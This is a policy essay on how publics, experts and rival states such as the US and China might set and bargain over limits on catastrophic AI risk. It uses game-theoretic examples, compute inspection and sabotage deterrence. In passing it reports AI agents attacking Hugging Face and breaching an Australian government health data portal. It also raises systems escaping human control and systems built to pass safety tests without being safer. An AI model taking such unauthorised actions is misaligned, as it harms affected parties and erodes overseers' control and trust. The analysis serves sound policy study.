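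The case for relying on experts is strongest in estimating the danger. Companies know what their models can do, and governments have secret intelligence about possible attackers, so ordinary voters would lack much of the relevant evidence. A regulator can also work on the problem full time and revise its rules as the evidence changes.

One compromise is for the public to choose the threshold and for experts to estimate the risk. Cremer and Kemp propose a similar split between the ethics of extinction and the study of how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set a limit, and note that American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they chose theirs.

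This division of labour fails when experts disagree. If their estimates range from 0.4% to 3% and the public has chosen a limit of 1%, somebody must decide whether to use the average, the highest estimate or something in between. That depends on whether it is worse to block a safe system or to allow a dangerous one, which is a question of values. An assembly could settle the question in advance, for example by requiring that even the most worried third of a panel put the risk below 1%. It would also have to decide who sits on the panel.

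### The case for leaving firms free

When the White House presented the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The best argument for this approach is that caution can do more harm than it prevents.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) work out when that happens, using a race much like the one in the experiment with rival companies. Developers who skip precautions move s times as fast as careful ones but may suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. If the race is short and its prize is large, skipping precautions is better for the whole group as long as the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/s. But developers who copy whoever earns more keep skipping them until that chance reaches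 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, the cut-offs are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps only between the two, because below 33% it holds back useful work and above 78% developers take precautions anyway.

These figures don't count harm to people outside the race. If each setback also did outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, skipping precautions would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 3.3%, a tenth of the original cut-off. The model is therefore a good argument against regulating mistakes that mostly hurt the company making them, but not against limiting the risk of catastrophe.

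Opponents of regulation also fear that it will protect the companies that already dominate the industry. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. The Accord gives this fear some support, because its signatories will meet to write standards and its text says that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. Six large companies could therefore end up shaping the rules for their smaller competitors.

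Legislators have responded by exempting smaller companies from some duties. In California and New York, only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and the EU's code allows simpler procedures for small firms. But a dangerous model would impose the same risk on the public whether a small or a large developer released it, so a limit on catastrophic risk would have to apply to both. Public money could perhaps pay for the small developer's tests.

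## How states with different tolerances can reach agreement

A country's limits on AI apply only within its borders, so a country with strict limits still faces the danger created by one with loose limits. Governments can try to bring their limits closer together by bargaining. The United States and China opened a dialogue on AI in 2026, but by late November they had not announced any limit on how powerful AI may become.

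### What governments have said and done

In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and President Trump agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said one purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

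China and the United States describe their AI dialogue differently. China's commerce ministry dates the first round to trade talks in September, which Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led. The US administration said the inaugural talks would take place in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it an "AI dialogue". United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round. Bessent expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

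The US and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Even with such a channel, the US government would have had nothing to report in July until OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

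Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to let AI launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account says AI must stay under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems.

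The EU's AI Act goes further than either country's laws. Smaller states have acted mainly through summits and the United Nations. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

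None of these governments has stated the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept, and that limit is hard to infer from their conduct. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", which suggests that he thinks the danger is small more than that he would tolerate a large one. Xi's emphasis on human control fits a low tolerance, but a country that is behind also gains when the leading country holds back, however dangerous it thinks AI is. The EU has few leading developers, so it loses less from strict rules.

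### Whether China is racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They see none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public statements or behaviour that clearly indicates this goal. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Technology companies, which stand to gain from this story, did much of the lobbying behind it. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

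Some evidence points the other way. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said its long-term goal was superintelligence. The White House has accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

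China's chip purchases are harder to interpret. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would presumably buy every chip it could get, unless it feared dependence on an American supplier more than delay.

Most of this evidence shows that China is competing in AI, which it could do by following closely behind the leader, and not that it would accept a higher risk of catastrophe to reach superintelligence first. But a secret programme would leave few public traces, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

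### The case for staying ahead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best argument that a democracy should accept more risk. A country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety when the most dangerous systems are close, and can negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. If an authoritarian state develops superintelligence first, it might be able to rule forever.

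If the government that values success at +100, a rival's victory at −400 and catastrophe at −900 faces a rival willing to run a 20% risk of catastrophe, letting the rival go ahead is worth −500. The government should accept up to a 60% risk of catastrophe to prevent that, even if it takes extinction entirely seriously. Aschenbrenner also gets some support from the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a clear lead makes it easier for both states to pause.

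The 60% threshold applies only if the rival is certain to go ahead. If the chance of that is only one in five, and the world otherwise stays as it is, holding back is worth −100 and the threshold falls to 20%. If the rival would not race, the threshold is 10%. The government's decision can therefore depend as much on its beliefs about China as on its beliefs about AI.

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons not to race: the United States might lose, a rival might attack, and humans might lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman also describe the last two dangers. Tension over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, makes war more likely. Racing also takes time and money away from safety research and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on that research.

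Rendall and colleagues also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States had superintelligence, and that its government would then either accept American terms or be overthrown with acceptable losses. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator in the United States. And a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety work instead of continuing to race. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 5% a month, a country that devotes a 12-month lead to it could lower a 20% risk to about 11%. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be safe.

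One recommendation is that the United States do safety research and share the results, even without an agreement. During the Cold War, it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. The comparison is imperfect, since a method that makes AI more controllable may also make it more useful to a rival. But racing would be hard to justify on present evidence, because the argument for it depends on China racing too, which nobody has shown.

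### Paying a state to wait

Suppose a tolerant state could delay a project by a year, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. This state values success 200 units more than catastrophe, so the lower risk is worth 1 unit to it. It loses 2 units by getting the benefits a year later, so waiting would leave it 1 unit worse off. A cautious state values success 1,000 units more than catastrophe. If the tolerant state waits, the cautious state gains 5 units from the lower risk and loses 1 from the later benefits, which leaves it 4 units better off.

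Any payment between 1 and 4 leaves both states better off than no deal. The units are what each government would be willing to pay, so the result holds even if a gain of 1 matters more to one government than to the other.

The tolerant state could take the money and carry on in secret. Suppose the cautious state pays at the end of the year, and only if inspectors have found no cheating. A state that cheats avoids the cost of waiting and still collects the payment unless the inspectors catch it. It does better by complying if the chance of detection is greater than the cost of waiting, here set to 1, divided by the payment.

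| Payment | Tolerant state's gain | Cautious state's gain | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 29% |

Larger payments require less inspection because a state that cheats has more to lose. If the cautious state had to pay in advance, offering 2.5 would make sense only if that state was at least 62.5% sure that the other state would comply.

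Governments could offer many kinds of compensation. Tariff cuts would be convenient, because the US–China dialogue takes place within trade talks that also cover tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's imports from the other. Advanced chips would be a bad choice, because they could speed up the project that the compensation is meant to delay.

### What can break the bargain

The tolerant state gains by exaggerating how much waiting costs it. Suppose waiting is worth 4 to the cautious state, which thinks the cost to the tolerant state is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and can make only one offer of payment. An offer just above 3 will certainly succeed and leave the cautious state almost 1 better off. An offer just above 1 would leave it almost 3 better off if accepted, but would succeed only half the time, for an average gain of about 1.5. The cautious state should therefore make the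 low offer. If the true cost is 3, the tolerant state will refuse, although a payment of 3.5 would have helped both.

The tolerant state can't solve this by stating its true cost, because a state with a cost of 1 would also claim a cost of 3. The tolerant state might start a dangerous project just to prove that it is willing, or to be paid for stopping. The cautious state also has a reason to hide how worried it is, because it would have to pay more if the other state knew. Governments may therefore sound less afraid of AI than they are. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports Trump's remark that "Whoever wins SI wins", and this incentive is one reason not to treat the remark as a measure of his tolerance.

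Promises may also fail when power shifts. Suppose two equal states agree to share the benefits of AI, 50 each, but one later pulls ahead and could take 90, leaving the other with 10. If they had raced instead, there would have been a 15% chance of catastrophe, worth 0 to both, and otherwise each would have had an even chance of getting 90 or 10. Racing is therefore worth 42.5 to each on average. A state that expects the other to pull ahead should prefer the agreement only if it is at least about 81% sure the other will keep its promise.

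Power can shift within countries too. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. His party suffered setbacks in the November 2026 midterm elections, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that changing politics in Washington would test the truce with China.

States outside the deal may also go ahead with development. In the example, if there is more than a 75% chance that an outsider will build an equally dangerous system during the delay, the deal is worth less than 1 to the cautious state, so no payment would satisfy both states. A survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020. Most of them probably can't compete with today's leading companies, so for now an agreement between two states could cover much of the danger.

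### Sharing the benefits

Sharing benefits makes losing less bad, which reduces the difference in tolerance that comes from fear of a rival. If the government that values a rival's victory at −400 could count on keeping its independence and getting a share of the gains, it might value the same victory at −100. Assuming the rival's AI would be safe, the government's risk threshold would then fall from 50% to 20%, even though it would consider extinction just as bad as before.

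The main objection, which also applies to companies' pledges to donate windfall profits, is that nobody could force the winner to pay. States could reduce this problem by transferring some of the benefits early or by building the most advanced AI together. Some writers propose an international monopoly on advanced AI research, similar to the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, and Rendall and colleagues expect the AI version to face some of the same obstacles.

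### Verifying computing power

Inspections can reduce each side's fear that a rival is secretly going ahead with development, even though they don't change either side's values or estimates of the danger. Training the most powerful models takes many specialised chips, which are easier to find than code. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of the models they train. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the developer's account of its work. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden model, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one used for that model.

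Inspecting a random sample of known chips can't reveal a hidden data centre, or one that a company rents abroad. Chinese companies have used American chips in other countries, which is why Washington restricted remote access on 16 November. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If the computing power needed for a given system fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years. Inspections may therefore work for only some years, and states would have to use that time to find something better.

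### Banning what everyone fears

States with different values can still agree to ban anything that is too dangerous for all of them. If one state accepts risks of up to 1% and another up to 20%, a ban on steps with a 30% risk prohibits nothing that either wants to do. Bessent has said the US–China dialogue could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Xi's call to keep AI under human control overlaps with the first of these.

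However, such a ban leaves out risks between 1% and 20%, where the two states disagree. Even a ban that both want can be vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which military operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. A commander might approve a whole campaign or each strike, and may accept the machine's recommendation when there is no time to think.

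Governments may also be wrong about which fears they share. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system that could automate part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might find such automation attractive.

### Promises with conditions

A state that fears being left behind can promise to hold back as long as its rival does. The main objection is that if one state refuses to hold back, all the others are released from their promises, and each side may claim that the other broke the agreement first.

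States that disagree about how dangerous AI is can sometimes agree to pause if specific evidence of danger appears. Suppose a pause would cost a confident state $10 billion, and would be worth $10 billion to a worried state if AI is dangerous and nothing otherwise. The worried state thinks there is a 60% chance that AI is dangerous, so it would pay at most $6 billion for an immediate pause, which is too little for the confident state to accept. They could instead agree to pause only if a test shows that the leading systems can escape human control. If the test is accurate, this promise is still worth $6 billion to the worried state. The confident state thinks there is only a 5% chance of such a result, so it expects the promise to cost $0.5 billion. An upfront payment of $1 billion would leave both better off.

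This works because the two states expect different results. It doesn't help states that agree about the danger but differ in their values. It also requires a test that both states trust, and a state that expected to fail might design its systems to pass the test without making them safer.

### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

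Sabotage can deny a state the benefits of its project, so the threat of it can restrain a state whatever its values or beliefs. The government in the earlier examples gains 50 on average by going ahead at a 5% risk. If sabotage would waste an investment worth 30, the government should give up the project once the chance of successful sabotage is above 62.5%. It also has less reason to race out of fear, because its rival's project would face the same threat.

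If the threat is credible, the most cautious state that can carry it out sets the limit for everyone. This is the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, and it has the same drawback as a veto.

The chief objection is that sabotage could start a war. Suppose a cautious state thinks a rival's project carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. An attack has a 70% chance of stopping the project, which lowers that risk by 10.5 percentage points, but also a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war. If the state considers a nuclear war as bad as the catastrophe, it gains almost nothing by attacking. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, but by then it might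 be too late.

Rendall and colleagues also list *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, among the calls for international restrictions or a moratorium on frontier AI. Any such agreement needs a way to respond to a state that breaks it. Sabotage could be one response, but trade penalties would be far less likely to start a war.

### What simulation games found

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from running 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising* between 2020 and 2024. Participants play governments and companies, such as the US and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Baidu, that are trying to develop transformative AI.

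In the games, good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, which players found hard. They often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most frequent events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and a side that was losing often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress but didn't stop it.

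The facilitators came to see a guarantee of independence for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to success. The guarantee made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory, which in the race models corresponds to lower enmity.

These findings are weak evidence about real governments, because they rest on the facilitators' impressions and the players had no real countries at stake. The designers built the game around a race and meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so we can learn little from the racing. The players' deception is somewhat more informative, because they chose to break agreements they had made themselves.

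### States without a seat at the table

A deal between the United States and China could still be bad for everyone else. Suppose they agree to accept a risk of up to 10%. By the earlier calculation, a country that gets a tenth of the benefit but would bear the full loss should accept only about 1.1%.

Such countries have already suffered small-scale harm. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The planned incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing, so nothing announced so far would oblige either to warn Australia. Washington wrote the November chip rules to contain a third country, but they also require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. American companies are exempt.

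Leaving bystanders out can also prevent a worthwhile deal. Suppose a delay costs the tolerant state 1 and is worth only 0.8 to its rival, so the two cannot agree. If 50 other countries would each gain 0.1, the delay is worth 5.8 in total. But no single country would pay the missing 0.2, which is more than it would gain, and each would prefer the others to pay. They would need an organisation to collect contributions from all of them.

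Some small states have more influence than their size suggests. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A country that hosts data centres can demand inspections as a condition of building them. Most states have no such leverage and depend on international bodies. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to all governments. Both can only advise, and neither covers military uses. China's proposal to give the UN a central role would offer these states more say, but it would bind China only if the new body could overrule its most powerful members, which the Security Council cannot do.
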